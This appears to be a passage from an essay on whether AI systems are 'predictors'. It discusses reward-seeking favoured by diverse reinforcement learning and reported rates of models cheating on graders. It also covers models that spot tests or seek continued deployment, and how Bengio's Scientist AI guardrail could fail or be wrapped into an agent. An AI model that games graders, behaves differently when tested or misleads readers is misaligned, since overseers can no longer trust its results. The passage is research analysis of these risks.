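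*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, because a trick that works in one environment doesn't help in the next, whereas working out what the grader rewards helps a little everywhere. Invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose each environment has its own trick, whose odds double with every round of training there, while the odds of reward-seeking grow by only a seventh per round, as in the example above, but do so in every environment. After 100 rounds in a single environment, the trick is far ahead. After one round in each of 100 environments, the odds of each trick have only doubled, while the odds of reward-seeking have grown about 630,000-fold, enough to make it the norm even if it started at one in 10,000.

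That calculation assumes that asking "what does the grader want?" is the same trait in every environment, though a model might not treat it as one, and that the trait helps everywhere. Researchers could measure whether each assumption holds. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from several organisations, introduces a framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to quantify the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that people can test claims they now mostly argue about in words. The researchers checked the framework on several training set-ups and models.

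Such a strategy could also aim at something other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several related motivations that training might favour about equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. For example, a model that wanted its developers to keep using it would also try to please the grader, as long as the grader's verdict affected whether they did. Højmark and colleagues' test wouldn't distinguish this model from one that wanted reward for its own sake, and they say their definition covers both models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it as a means to something else.

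All of these models are predictors on the output reading. The early and late snapshots of o3 both output probabilities for the next token, and so did the two copies that broke their promises 87% and 9% of the time.

### One label, many rates of cheating

The same is true when people compare finished products. Højmark and colleagues report that the testing organisation METR detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In a hypothetical case, model A cheats in 1% of its runs and model B in 60%.

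Models A and B are both language models that began by learning to predict text, yet B cheats and A hardly ever does. Being a statistical system can't explain this difference, because both models are statistical systems. The explanation has to come from something that differs between them, such as the environments they trained in, how carefully the graders checked, or what the developers did when they caught cheating.

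Merely saying that A and B both have goals doesn't explain the difference between them either. Saying that one wants to pass the grader more than the other does might explain it, if someone measured that separately, for instance with Højmark and colleagues' method, and found that the models that respond most to beliefs about the grader also cheat most. A model could also have a low score because it is good at spotting tests, which is a reason to take both measurements.

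### Building a predictor on purpose

So far "predictor" has described existing systems, but some researchers want to build new ones that fit the description. The idea of an oracle, an AI that answers questions but doesn't act, is more than a decade old. Its most developed recent version is in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, the same year to work on it.

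A Scientist AI would have two parts. One would propose theories that could explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. It should not imitate people. A language model learns that people often write a certain sentence, whereas a Scientist AI would try to explain why they write it and separately estimate whether it is true. It would therefore not need to play the role of an embezzler to answer a question about one.

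The Scientist AI should also weigh all the plausible theories instead of relying on the most probable one. Suppose someone asks whether a new industrial process is safe. Under one theory, which has a probability of 90%, the chance of an explosion is 0.1%. Under another, which has a probability of 10%, the chance is 30%. The risk is 0.1% if we consider only the more probable theory, but about 3% if we average over both, weighted by their probabilities. Bengio and colleagues propose to use such estimates as a guardrail. When another AI agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will do harm, and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

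This proposal uses nearly all the readings to set requirements for the system. The accuracy reading must be true of its predictions about the world, not just about what people write. The aim reading must be false of it, and its training must not produce any goal as a side effect. "It is a predictor" is a specification here, and a system can fail to meet it even if its makers call it a predictor.

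The earlier threats are then ways the guardrail could fail. If its estimates affect what people do, and later training scores it on the results, it could learn to favor estimates that make events predictable. Bengio and colleagues propose to prevent this by having the system answer as if its answer would have no effect. That works for a question about last year's bank runs, but it is harder to apply when someone needs to know what will happen after the forecast comes out, because the forecast's effect is then part of the question.

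Another difficulty is that exact Bayesian reasoning over all plausible theories is far too slow. Bengio and colleagues expect a neural network to approximate it, and to do so more closely with more computing power. But the guarantee applies only to the exact calculation. Psychologists who said that people are Bayesian up to an approximation were in much the same position, except that here someone would be relying on the approximation to prevent an accident. Someone therefore needs to state in advance how large the errors may be and on which kinds of question.

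*Conditioning Predictive Models*, which considers using language models purely as predictors, raises a more peculiar problem. When a very good predictor of text is asked for a brilliant paper on AI safety from 2040, it has to predict who would be writing such papers by then. If it predicts that the author is probably an AI that misleads its readers, an accurate prediction is a misleading paper, and producing one fully meets the predictor's specification. A Scientist AI would be less exposed to this problem because its users would ask whether a claim is true, not what somebody would write. But it would have to distinguish the two questions even on subjects where nearly all its data are things that somebody wrote.

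The longest-standing objection is that people will turn the predictor into an agent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that agents will beat tools commercially and will also be better at thinking, because a system that can choose which experiments to run or what to calculate next learns faster than one that waits for questions. Turning a predictor into an agent takes very little code. If a predictor gives plan A a 20% chance of winning a contract, plan B 50% and plan C 70%, one line of code can pick C and another can carry it out. The predictor still has no goals, but the program as a whole selects actions for their effect on an outcome. The safeguard proposed by Bengio and colleagues therefore depends on who controls the surrounding software, and nothing about the predictor can guarantee that. Developers are also not moving toward this approach.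 Højmark and colleagues note that the leading laboratories are still scaling up reinforcement learning massively.

The specification can still be useful. A guardrail only has to spot harm well enough that companies will pay for it or governments will require it; it doesn't have to beat agents in the market. Parts of the specification can also be tested with existing methods. One could teach one copy of a Scientist AI that its grader rewards reassuring answers and another copy that it rewards alarming ones, then ask both for the chance that the industrial process will explode. What the grader rewards has no bearing on explosions, so if the system meets the specification, both copies should give the same figure, 3%.
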